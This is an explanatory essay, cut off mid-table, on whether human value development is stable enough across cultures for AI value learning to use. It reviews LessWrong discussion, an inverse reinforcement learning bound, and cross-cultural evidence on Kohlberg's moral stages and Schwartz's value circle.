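# Do human values develop in a stable way across cultures, and could AI value learning use it?

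## The claim and its parts

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that aims to have an AI infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a written list. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. People disagree about what matters, both between and within societies, and change their minds over a lifetime, so a value learner has no single, fixed set of values to infer. Some alignment researchers hope that values may still develop through a process common to all human beings, one regular enough to write down and give to an AI.

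A short and fairly complete version of this hope appears in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum for informal alignment research, in the thread *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* The commenter proposes that values arise as the brain makes sense of the world, beginning with its own body. The brain learns how the body functions and that it works better with coordinated senses and reflexes. It then forms the idea of interests and desires, since following them gets the body food and rest. Relationships come next, because cooperation satisfies wants better than going alone, so a good relationship feels good and the thought of losing one hurts. Finally, the brain picks up the norms and values of groups, because a person with a stable, predictable identity has less conflict with others. The commenter suspects a further step in adulthood, similar to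 the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages, in which people handle tension between groups by becoming more fluid.

In a later restatement, the commenter described the process as the brain learning to keep its body healthy. Language and culture help by naming things and suggesting behaviours, but people would pick up the principles even without an existing society. A reader objected that this describes any mind, not specifically a human one. The commenter agreed, and said the human part comes from the body's needs (food, temperature, reproduction) and from the surroundings, such as how many other people there are and where resources come from. This concedes a lot, because the four steps alone don't determine whether a child ends up caring most about piety, wealth or independence.

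### Values, preferences and rewards

A value is a relatively lasting view of what is important, which guides choices across many situations. A preference ranks particular options and may change with the situation. Reward is the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour in a learning brain or program. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives more or less reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more.

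In ordinary life, what people do can differ from what they say they want. One participant in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* describes two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit. One succeeds and the other smokes until he dies. Judging by their behaviour, the brothers want opposite things, though both would say they want to quit. The other participant had proposed defining human values as whatever people's actions tend to bring about, but conceded that the word better fits what people say they want.

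In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala also argues that it is not enough to define values as preferences. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the reward to expect from a given situation onwards, so under this proposal values depend on reward but are not the same as reward.

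### Four premises

The hope needs four things to be true:

1. Value formation is developmental: people acquire values through a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
2. The pattern of that process is stable across cultures and generations.
3. The pattern can be formalised, which means that somebody can state it precisely enough to simulate.
4. A value learner would do better with the formal pattern than without it.

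The parts of the claim can fail separately. Children might develop in an orderly way within each society but differently from one society to the next. A pattern might also recur everywhere but be impossible to state more exactly than "children learn from those around them". Formalising the pattern must also save work, and it would save little if predicting a person's values required a record of every event in their childhood.

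In *All of Gunnar_Zarncke's Comments + Replies*, Gunnar_Zarncke briefly argues for formalisation. Genes and humans reproduce themselves, people relearn symbols, and societies reproduce values; in each case a structure persists through intermediate forms such as babies and language. Zarncke thinks it plausible that one class of formal representations describes what persists, how the layers embed in one another, and how the transfer works. Linda Linsefors replied that the way society passes between generations might hold clues to value learning, but that whatever all self-replicating things have in common is one level too abstract, and she wanted the mechanistic details. If she is right, formalisation could succeed without helping a value learner.

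The premise about usefulness also covers two projects. An engineer could give an AI the pattern as a prior (what a learner assumes before it sees the data), so that the AI can infer people's values from less evidence. Or the engineer could put the AI through a process like human value development, hoping it will develop similar values. The second project may need a much more detailed pattern than the first.

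### Why researchers want a regularity

The general motive, as *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues, is that information about the alignment target can lead to better or easier alignment methods. The paper also calls "human values" an "almost intentionally nebulous" term.

Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) tries to put a number on the gain. The setting is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Zarncke borrows a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations *m* that a learner requires:

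$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here *k* is the number of separate features on which reward depends, *γ* sets how far ahead the demonstrator looks, *ε* is the acceptable error and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. With a horizon of about 100 steps (*γ* = 0.99), an error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.05, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations, while ten require about 120 million. Zarncke rounds the reduction to a factor of 200 and concludes that people's values are learnable only because evolution restricted motivation to a few narrow channels.

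The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that suffices, and a learner might manage with far fewer, so the formula cannot show that complex values are out of reach. (Zarncke professes confidence only in the direction, not in the numbers.) A reader of the post raised a deeper objection: even if the reward functions in the brain stem are fairly simple, the values that a brain learns from them also depend on a lifetime of complicated experience. A short description of the reward therefore gives no useful limit on the length of a description of the values. If that is correct, as it seems to be, simple reward functions are not enough for a value learner, which also needs some regularity in how experience turns into values.

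Alignment papers seldom reach such questions, because most do not say what they take values to be. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in. The sample favors preference-based work because it was drawn from papers citing four well-known works on training language models and other systems from human feedback, where preferences are the training data. The review also finds that 53% of the papers treat values as static. This is the finding most relevant to how values develop, but it is also one of the least reliable, since pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, little better than chance. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen questions in its own table average about 70%.

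McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and called their definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Some authors define it as the coordination of objective functions, while others describe a broad goal and give no direction for reaching it. Part of the screening admitted only papers that at least attempted a definition, so definitions in the wider literature are probably no better. McKinlay and colleagues describe values as "guiding factors shared across cultures", which presupposes an answer to the question of how much cultures share.

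### What could be universal

In an invented hill village, six-year-olds herd goats and mind their younger siblings, and nearly every adult thinks obedience is an important quality in a child. In an invented city far away, six-year-olds go to school, and most parents would rather hear them argue than obey. The two societies differ in how much they value obedience, but they might still have any of four things in common.

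One candidate is a developmental sequence, an order in which abilities or values appear, each depending on earlier ones. Perhaps children in both places first obey to avoid a scolding, later to please someone they love, and then because they think it right to respect their elders, though city children give that last reason much less weight. Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral judgment are a well-known claim of this type. The order could hold even if villagers teach obedience by punishment and city children learn it by copying their friends, even if obedience goes with ambition in the village and modesty in the city, and even if nothing about a family's circumstances predicts how much obedience it wants.

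The common element could also be a value structure, the pattern of which values go together and which conflict. In both places, people who prize obedience might also prize tradition and care less for independence, even if the two places differ in how much people prize each value on average. This claim is about how the finished values fit together, not how people acquired them. The structure could be the same even if villagers learned obedience first and city people learned independence first, by different means and for reasons unconnected with their surroundings.

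A shared learning mechanism is compatible with much more variety. Suppose every child comes to value whatever adults respond to warmly. In the village, adults respond warmly to obedience, and in the city, to a clever objection. The same mechanism then produces different values, in a different order and in different combinations. Quintin Pope, answering in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, wrote that people with identical reward circuitry would still end up with very different values, depending on which strategies had led to reward in their past. Shard theory, an account of how reward shapes values, builds on the same idea. Under such a mechanism, similar living conditions need not produce similar values either. Two villages with the same goats and cliffs could develop different values because one of them once had a revered teacher who praised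 argument.

A reaction norm, finally, is a rule that maps conditions of life to outcomes. One such rule would be that adults come to prize obedience where a child's mistake can lose a family its herd, but not where mistakes do little harm. The same rule would then produce different values in a village and a city, and we would expect a village family that moved to the city to drift towards city values, perhaps over a generation. The rule could work through strict parents in one place and through schools or religion in another. People in different places would not have to acquire values in the same order, and obedience could be associated with different values in each place.

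Each kind of regularity would help a value learner in a different way. It could use the sequence to guess what a ten-year-old is likely to care about later, or the structure to estimate a person's other values after asking about three. With a reaction norm, it could make a reasonable starting guess about a community it had never encountered, based on facts about livelihood and danger. The learning mechanism is the most general of these regularities but needs the most data, since simulating it requires a record of what the person lived through. The LessWrong commenter explicitly claims a sequence and implies a mechanism in which whatever works for the body comes to feel rewarding. The commenter's concession about bodily needs and surroundings also implies something like a reaction norm, though the commenter does not say which surroundings lead to which values.

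### Stable in what sense

"Stable" also needs careful definition. Suppose a researcher asks a hundred villagers at the age of 20, and again at 50, how important obedience is to them on a six-point scale. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone's score rises by one point, the average changes but the ranking doesn't. If the people who valued obedience most trade scores with those who valued it least, rank-order stability falls even though the average is unchanged. The structure, meaning which values go together, can persist through both kinds of change, provided that the people who care most about obedience at 50, whoever they are by then, also care most about tradition.

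Because each generation consists of different people, rank order across generations has to refer to units that persist, such as countries or family lines, while average levels and structure are easier to compare. A value learner would depend on stable rank order when it relies on an old profile of one person, on stable average levels when it applies last decade's survey to this decade's population, and on stable structure when it fills gaps in what people have told it.

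### Who is in the sample

Much of the evidence on how people develop comes from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. A larger sample does not solve this problem if the additional participants lead the same kind of life. Even a study of twenty countries offers limited help if all the participants are university students. An order of development found in Boston, Toronto and London may be common to all children, or it may result from the school timetable that the three cities share. Similar living conditions can also hide a reaction norm. If every family in a study is safe and well fed, researchers cannot see how danger or hunger affects the value placed on obedience, and they may mistake what they find under those conditions for a human constant.

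The data behind value learning may have the same weakness, and readers often cannot check. Smart and colleagues found that, of the 94 papers they reviewed, 91% name no particular group whose values an AI should follow, and only 29 report how many people did the rating. One paper in the sample, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledges that its procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labelers and researchers.

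## Kohlberg's stages of moral judgment across cultures

In the strictest version of stable value development, every child would follow the same fixed sequence. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed such a sequence for moral judgment in his 1958 doctoral thesis and spent decades testing and revising it. He built on the work of the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who had found that children under about ten treat rules as fixed and judge an act by the damage it does. They think a boy who breaks fifteen cups while helping his mother has done worse than one who breaks a single cup while stealing cookies. Older children consider intentions and understand that people can change rules by agreement. Kohlberg suspected that moral thinking continues to develop through adolescence, and he tested this by interviewing 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16.

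### The interview and the six stages

Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview presents stories in which two things people care about conflict. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer and a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done that, keeps asking why, and adds questions such as whether he had a right to the drug and what sentence a judge should give him. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, explains that the scorer is interested in the reasoning, not in whether the answer is yes or no.

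Kohlberg sorted the reasoning into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it and do not punish it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2. Individual interest and exchange | It serves one's own interests, or it is a fair deal | He can steal it, since his wife may return the favour |
| 3. Good relationships | It comes from good motives and meets the expectations of family and community | No husband should sit and watch his wife die |
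| 4. Social order | It upholds the laws and duties that keep society working | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone did this |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects the rights and procedures that any good society would have | Her right to live outweighs property, so the judge should punish him lightly |
| 6. Universal principles | It gives every person equal respect | Even the druggist would agree, if he did not know whose place he would occupy |

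The first two stages are "preconventional", because the child does not yet reason as a member of society. Stages 3 and 4 are "conventional", and stages 5 and 6 are "postconventional". Kohlberg later removed stage 6 from the scoring manual because almost nobody reasoned that way consistently and he could not use his stories to distinguish it from stage 5.

People at different stages can use the same words. Suppose a boy of ten and a man of thirty both say that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law. When the interviewer asks what is bad about breaking the law, the boy can add only that Heinz will go to jail, so the scorer puts him at stage 1. The man says that nobody could rely on anything if people broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason, which puts him at stage 4. People can also disagree about Heinz and be at the same stage. A child who says that Heinz may steal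 the drug because it isn't something big and Heinz won't get punished is at stage 1, like the boy.

### What a strict stage model predicts

Kohlberg thought that people move to a new stage when they meet arguments their present way of thinking cannot handle. He did not think that the stages unfold from a genetic plan or that parents teach them one by one. Each stage keeps what the previous one got right and corrects a weakness in it. For example, people at stage 4 still understand that Heinz had good motives, but they also ask what would happen if everyone with good motives stole. If development works this way, the order of the stages is close to a logical necessity and should not depend on what a culture teaches.

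Some experiments fit this account. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) describes a 1966 experiment in which children advanced most after hearing arguments one stage above their own, rather than two above or one below. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led weekly classroom debates about moral dilemmas, and over half of his pupils rose a full stage in twelve weeks. Later attempts to repeat this usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, according to Crain.

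A strict stage model predicts that people never skip a stage or slip back, that the order of stages is the same in every society, and that a person reasons at much the same stage whatever the topic. It allows for people developing at different speeds and stopping at different points. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* gives a strict version of the rule against slipping back, in which, barring mental illness or loss of mental capacity, reasoning moves up and "never down, within test accuracy limits". The qualification about test accuracy means that the less accurate the test, the more backward movement defenders of the theory can attribute to error.

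Most of the early evidence was cross-sectional. Researchers interviewed children of different ages and found higher stages among the older ones. Because these studies did not follow the same children over time, they could not show whether any particular child went through the stages in order. The first two large longitudinal studies retested the same teenagers every three years, and in both, some participants seemed to skip a stage and others seemed to fall back.

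Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring manual, which he already thought gave too much weight to people's conclusions and too little to their reasoning. He and his colleagues developed the new rules using seven boys from the Chicago sample, then applied them to 51 others, whom they had retested every three or four years over two decades. This time nobody skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of regression. Four other longitudinal studies gave similar results, although two found regression in up to 15% of participants.

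Keeping the seven boys separate from the 51 was good practice. But Kohlberg changed the definitions after the old ones produced results that contradicted his theory, and he tested the new ones on boys from the same original Chicago study. The result is therefore decent evidence that the revised stages come in order in Chicago. Testing the theory more widely required studying people who had grown up elsewhere.

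### The cross-cultural record

The psychologist John Snarey collected that evidence in a 1985 review of 45 studies, most of them cross-sectional, from 27 countries. He concluded that skipped stages and regressions were rare, and never more frequent than measurement error could explain. Once he allowed for the ages of the people in each sample, stages 1 to 3 or 4 appeared almost everywhere. Edwards (1985), in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"*, adds that scorers had no trouble recognising the two lowest stages in any cultural sample tested by then.

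At the upper end, however, Snarey found no postconventional reasoning in any of the eight traditional tribal or village societies in his review, though it occurred in many urban samples. Three years later, Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, still judged that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. That is compatible with Snarey's finding, because the stages can follow the same order everywhere even if people in some societies do not reach the last ones.

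In 2007, John Gibbs, a colleague and critic of Kohlberg's, worked with Snarey and two others to review 75 studies in 23 countries that had used a different instrument, the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure. Instead of presenting stories, it asks people directly how important it is to keep a promise, save a life or obey the law, and why. Older groups again gave more mature reasons than younger ones, and reasoning at around stage 3 was common by adolescence in very different societies.

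A second method gave the same broad result, so that result does not depend on the story about Heinz. The review is weaker evidence on the other points. Gibbs had helped to design the instrument, which scores only the first four stages and so cannot detect the upper two in any culture. Comparing age groups, in however many countries, also gives little evidence about whether individuals skip stages or regress. The case for a strict order still depends mainly on the few longitudinal studies.

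### Why villages seem to stop at stage 3 or 4

Kohlberg's own explanation was that village life offers little to challenge stage 3, because care and empathy work well among people who know each other. A young person who moves to a city sees that care and empathy have little effect between strangers, begins to see the need for a formal legal structure, and moves towards stage 4. On this view, circumstances keep villagers at an earlier stage of moral development.

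Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) offered a rival explanation in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* after studying Kokwet, a community of 54 Kipsigis households in western Kenya. They interviewed six men whom neighbours regularly asked to help settle disputes, and six men of similar age, schooling, religion and wealth who did not have that reputation. The researchers adapted Kohlberg's stories to Kenya, and at least one scorer did not know who had said what.

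The leaders scored higher in five of the six matched pairs. The exception was a politically shrewd man who often held office but whom nobody asked to settle disputes outside his own family. But the gap was small. On a scale where 200 means pure stage 2 and 300 means pure stage 3, all twelve men scored between 257 and 321, and none used stage 5 or 6.

Harkness and colleagues thought this made sense given how Kokwet settles disputes. People there hold meetings to restore peace between those who will go on living side by side, and only public opinion enforces a settlement. Stages 5 and 6 presuppose a fixed code of law, formal courts, and a government separate from the people it governs. Harkness and colleagues therefore saw the upper stages as an abstraction of Western law and government rather than a more adequate morality for everyone. If they are right, the top of Kohlberg's scale behaves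 like a reaction norm, in which how a society is organised determines which kind of moral reasoning its members come to use.

A third possibility is that villagers and others reason at the higher stages but the scorers fail to recognise it. Snarey, Kohlberg and a colleague first guessed that some arguments about the good of the collective in interviews from Israeli kibbutzim were stage 4, then moved them to stage 5 on closer study. In another study, the unity of all life emerged as a moral principle among Indian participants, but Kohlberg's scheme does not include it. In Ladakh, a culturally Tibetan region of northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the researchers blamed the scale, which they thought could not deal with principles of cooperation and nonviolence.

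Scores on the scale matched local opinion about who was morally wise in Kokwet but apparently not in Ladakh, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the Kokwet result. Edwards argues that the scoring manual can be repaired, because Kohlberg's group built it from interviews and could extend it with better ones. That may be true, but each time scorers learn to assign a higher stage to unfamiliar arguments, the theory fits more societies and becomes harder to refute.

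The three explanations can all be partly true, and none gives much reason to doubt the lower stages. Gibbs had already proposed in the 1970s that only the first four stages are developmental stages in Piaget's sense, and that stages 5 and 6 are reflections about morality that depend on education and culture. Kohlberg later accepted a weaker version of this view.

### Care, convention and purity

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had taken male reasoning as the standard. Her best-known example compares two children's answers about Heinz. Jake is sure that Heinz should steal the drug, because life is worth more than anything else. Amy talks about what the wife's survival means to her husband, and says she might think differently in another context. Amy would probably score at a conventional stage under Kohlberg's manual, but Gilligan thought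 she was reasoning well in terms of care instead of justice. Later reviews found only small average differences between the sexes, so Gilligan's claim about men and women has not held up well. Her criticism of the scale has held up better, because Kohlberg conceded that his stories and scoring left out special obligations to family, friends and one's own groups. These obligations matter a great deal in the societies that scored low.

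Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, disputed the claim that children at stage 1 think "wrong" means forbidden and punished. He found that even very young children think some rules depend on authority and others don't. In their view, a teacher can make it all right to chew gum in class or leave a coat on the floor, but hitting another child is wrong even if the school principal, a parent or God allows it. Turiel and his colleagues argued that children work this out by seeing how victims react and imagining the same thing happening to themselves.

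The difference between the tasks helps reconcile the two findings. Turiel asked about simple cases with an obvious victim, while Kohlberg asked children to defend a choice between two goods. A child may know that hitting is wrong long before being able to say why. If so, children grasp part of morality early, and the stages describe how people later learn to argue about it. James Rest and his colleagues, who revised Kohlberg's theory in the 1990s, kept a sequence from conventional to postconventional thinking instead of adopting Turiel's separate domains. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) presents their model as built on Kohlberg's core assumptions.

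Most of the early studies of Turiel's distinction between morality and convention took place in American classrooms, so it is unclear how widely the distinction applies. Edwards examined records of Luo children in Kenya, aged 2 to 12, talking to each other and to adults, and concluded that the community treated as moral some rules that Americans would call conventions.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder raised the same objection, using evidence from Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India. He and two colleagues reported in 1987 that Brahman adults and children considered it a serious moral offence for a widow to eat fish, or for a son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Shweder later distinguished three kinds of moral thinking: an ethic of autonomy, concerned with harm and rights; an ethic of community, concerned with duty and hierarchy; and an ethic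 of divinity, concerned with purity and sacred order. In his view, Kohlberg and Turiel had treated the ethic of autonomy as the whole of morality.

Turiel replied that the disagreement might be about facts. People who believe that a widow injures her husband's spirit by eating fish are condemning harm, just as Americans do, and differ only over what causes it. Haidt (1993) tested whether perceived harm could explain moral condemnation, using stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. The participants were Brazilians and North Americans of high and low social class. Students at elite universities mostly called such acts a matter of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong, and how they felt about an act predicted their judgments better than whether they thought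 it did harm.

This is a serious problem for any theory that limits morality to harm and rights. It is also a problem for the idea that each culture has a single morality of its own, because social class and education divided people within a country, just as nationality divided people between countries. In *Moral lives across cultures*, Wainryb criticises researchers for describing entire societies, and even continents, as uniformly devoted to rights or to duties. *Moral Development in Culture* similarly argues that autonomy and interdependence coexist in people's thinking in both Western and non-Western societies.

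Jensen and McKenzie propose that each of Shweder's three ethics develops along its own path over a lifetime. Reasoning about autonomy appears early and stays fairly stable into adulthood, though the particular reasons change with age. The other two ethics depend more on where a child grows up. For example, religious reasons may become common during adolescence in a devout community but stay rare in a secular one. This account replaces Kohlberg's single sequence of stages with several paths that depend partly on culture, so a value learner would need to know something about the culture before it could use them.

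### Are there stages at all?

In a stage theory, people's thinking is organised as a whole, and that organisation changes as they develop, rather than their thinking simply improving with age. Robert Kegan extended this idea from moral arguments to the entire adult personality. In his theory, people develop by becoming able to examine something that used to control them. Small children are controlled by their impulses. Older children can manage their impulses but are governed by their needs and interests. Adolescents learn to weigh their own interests against a relationship, but tend to adopt the views of the people around them. Some adults then develop their own system of values and use it to judge what others expect. A few later learn to see that system as partial and to consider it alongside others.

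The LessWrong commenter suspected this last step in adults. Kegan's account is closer to values than Kohlberg's because it concerns how people relate to whatever they care about, but the evidence for it is much thinner. That evidence comes largely from long interviews with American adults, many of them well educated, and includes nothing like Snarey's 45 studies. Kohlberg's top stages turned out to depend most on culture, which is a good reason to be careful with Kegan's.

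Even with Kohlberg's better-tested stages, people don't reason consistently at one stage, and the stages overlap. The boys in the Chicago sample reasoned at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas, which Crain considers a fair degree of consistency. In one Taiwanese study, people's scores could change depending on whether they took the father's or the son's part. Macmillan's textbook chart *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, based on the longitudinal data, shows gradual, overlapping changes rather than distinct steps. Stages 1 and 2 decline sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rises and then falls, and stage 4 climbs steadily into the twenties.

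In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replaced stages with schemas, which are general ways of making sense of a moral problem. A person can have several schemas at once and use some more often with age. They also narrowed the theory's scope, saying it works best for "macromorality", the laws, institutions and roles that structure a society, and less well for dealings between people who know each other. Schemas fit the waves better than stages do. But replacing stages with schemas loses the prediction that made Kohlberg's theory attractive, since a person could use one schema 60% of the time this year and 50% next year without contradicting the new theory.

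### Values or the reasons for them

The part of Kohlberg's theory that holds up is the order in which people tend to adopt different kinds of moral justification. In many unrelated societies, children first appeal to punishment and their own advantage, and later to relationships and their group's expectations. Some people later make arguments about the social system. Longitudinal evidence suggests that individuals seldom develop these justifications in a different order. Development beyond stage 4, and perhaps to stage 4 itself, depends on schooling and social organisation.

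Kohlberg never claimed that the order of the stages determines what people value. Crain illustrates this with people from two cultures who both reason at stage 4 but hold opposite values. Someone from a culture that discourages fighting may argue that there would be anarchy if everyone fought, while someone from a culture that encourages it may argue that society would break down if people did not defend their honour.

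Among the men of Kokwet, leaders and non-leaders reasoned differently but took nearly the same sides. In each group, four men thought it right to steal the drug and two thought it wrong. All six non-leaders and five of the six leaders said that a boy should hand over his earnings to his father, even though the father had promised he could keep them. All twelve considered theft worse than fraud. Harkness and colleagues argue that in a small, stable community everyone knows who the cheat is and social pressure will make him repay, whereas stealing from a neighbour attacks the trust everybody depends on. Twelve men from one village can't prove much, but facts about the village would have been more useful for predicting their verdicts than their stages.

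The 2007 review by Gibbs and his colleagues contains some evidence about values, since most participants in the countries covered rated saving a life, keeping a promise and similar values as important. But people who agree that both matter can still disagree about which should come first when they conflict, and those are the cases in which a value learner would need help. There is also a gap between moral reasoning and behaviour. A 1980 review of 75 studies found that the two are related, but that other factors, such as how much a person cares about being consistent, are needed to explain the connection.

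The sequence would still be somewhat useful to a value learner. If a nine-year-old in the invented hill village says she obeys her father because he would otherwise punish her, the learner should not conclude that she will stop valuing obedience once the threat is gone. She may well defend it at fifteen as a matter of trust within the family. But the learner cannot predict from her stage whether she will by then care more about obedience or independence.

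## Schwartz's circle of values from childhood to old age

Kohlberg's interviewers asked people to justify their choices, while psychologists who study personal values usually ask how much various things matter to people and then look at which answers go together. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the field's most widely used theory in 1992. He expected individuals and societies to rank values differently but to share a single value structure.

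### Ten values, or nineteen

Schwartz started from three problems that all human beings face. They have bodily needs, they have to coordinate with other people, and their groups have to survive. From these he derived ten basic values, which fall into four broader groups:

| Group | Basic values | What people who hold them want |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of those close to them |
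| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | To keep customs; to avoid upsetting others or breaking rules; safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources; success by their society's standards |
| Openness to change | Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction | Pleasure; excitement and novelty; independent thought and action |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, self-direction, is next to the first, universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both. If a girl leaves the invented hill village to travel alone, she gets excitement (stimulation) and can make her own decisions (self-direction). She also acts against values on the other side of the circle, because she breaks with custom (tradition), worries her parents (conformity) and gives up the safety of home (security).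 A person can care about both adventure and safety, but Schwartz claims that everyday choices keep forcing people to trade one for the other, so those who care a lot about one tend to care less about the other.

Neighbouring values blend into each other, so researchers can divide the circle into few values or many. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, partly because only the first accounted for the link between self-direction and the personality trait of openness. They also separated the security of society from personal security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for their own safety made no difference. Finally, they added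 two values to fill gaps on the circle. They placed face, which means protecting one's public image, between power and security, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

### The wave around the circle

A circle of values also implies a pattern in how the values relate to anything outside the questionnaire, such as voting or church attendance. The correlation should be highest for one value, fall steadily in both directions around the circle, and be lowest on the opposite side. Plotted in order, the correlations form a wave. If the wave is perfectly smooth, its formula is

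$$r_i = a + b\cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$$

where *r* is the correlation for value *i*, *θ* is that value's position on the circle, *φ* is the position of the peak, *b* is the height of the wave, and *a* moves the whole wave up or down.

Suppose a researcher asks parents in the hill village how strict they are, and strictness correlates most with conformity, at 0.40. With *a* at zero and the ten values spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, the formula gives these correlations:

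| Value | Predicted correlation with strictness |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.40 |
| Tradition, security | 0.32 |
| Benevolence, power | 0.12 |
| Universalism, achievement | −0.12 |
| Self-direction, hedonism | −0.32 |
| Stimulation | −0.40 |

The formula makes the same prediction for benevolence and power, which have little in common, because they are equally far from conformity. It has three unknowns, so a value learner could measure three correlations and predict the other seven. But real data are noisy, and the theory specifies only the order of the values, not equal spacing or an exact cosine.

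Researchers usually correct the scores before they calculate such correlations, because some people give high ratings to everything. They subtract each person's own average from each of that person's ratings, which is called centring. Here a village woman and a city man have each rated the four groups of values from 1 to 6:

| | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness | Average |
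|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, as rated | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Woman, centred | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Man, as rated | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Man, centred | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both rated openness 4, which is below her average and above his. The centred scores better predict what they will do when openness conflicts with something else. But if she really does care more than he does about everything, centring removes that difference too.

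### A test in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report the broadest recent test in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They analysed answers that researchers around the world had collected from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions. Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. A portrait might describe someone who wants to be wealthy. Respondents rated how much each person was like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits avoid the word "value", so they suit people who have never put their values into words.

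A measure is reliable if people answer the items for the same value in similar ways. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested this with Cronbach's alpha, a common index, and accepted an alpha above 0.60 for a value with only three items. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed in at least 41 groups. Independence of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in only 16 and humility in four. The four broad categories of values passed a stricter threshold of 0.70 in every group, so they are a safer basis for conclusions about an unfamiliar population.

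Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether the values formed a circle using multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. When they pooled the 49 groups with equal weight, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to line up with the pooled one and calculated how similar the two were on each dimension, counting anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates personal from social concerns, and 40 matched on the second, which separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines were clearly different on the second dimension, with scores below 0.85.

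So the perfect order describes the average of the groups. Comparing each group with that average is also a fairly lenient test, because every group contributes to the average and the rotation aligns the maps as closely as possible. Still, a match in 40 of 49 groups is a strong result given so many translations and ways of collecting data.

Groups in less developed countries tended to match the standard map less closely. How well a group matched on the second dimension correlated 0.48 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. People in these countries also tended not to distinguish clearly between power and achievement. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, people have less reason to separate one kind of self-interest from another. People with less schooling might also find the questionnaire harder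 to answer. If the first explanation is right, living conditions modestly affect the structure of values as well as how people rank them.

### What the scores allow one to compare

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. A simple model of one answer shows what can go wrong:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

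Here *x* is the rating a person gives to a portrait, *η* is how much the person cares about the value behind it, *λ* is how strongly the rating responds to that, *τ* is the level the ratings start from, and *ε* is error. Researchers test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it permits researchers to compare | Result in the 49 groups |
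|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which portraits belong to which value | Whether people distinguish the same values | Passed, though self-enhancement needed adjustments |
| Metric | Also *λ* | How values relate to each other and to other things | Passed for three of the four groups of values; self-enhancement came close after adjustments |
| Scalar | Also *τ* | How important a value is on average | Failed for all four |

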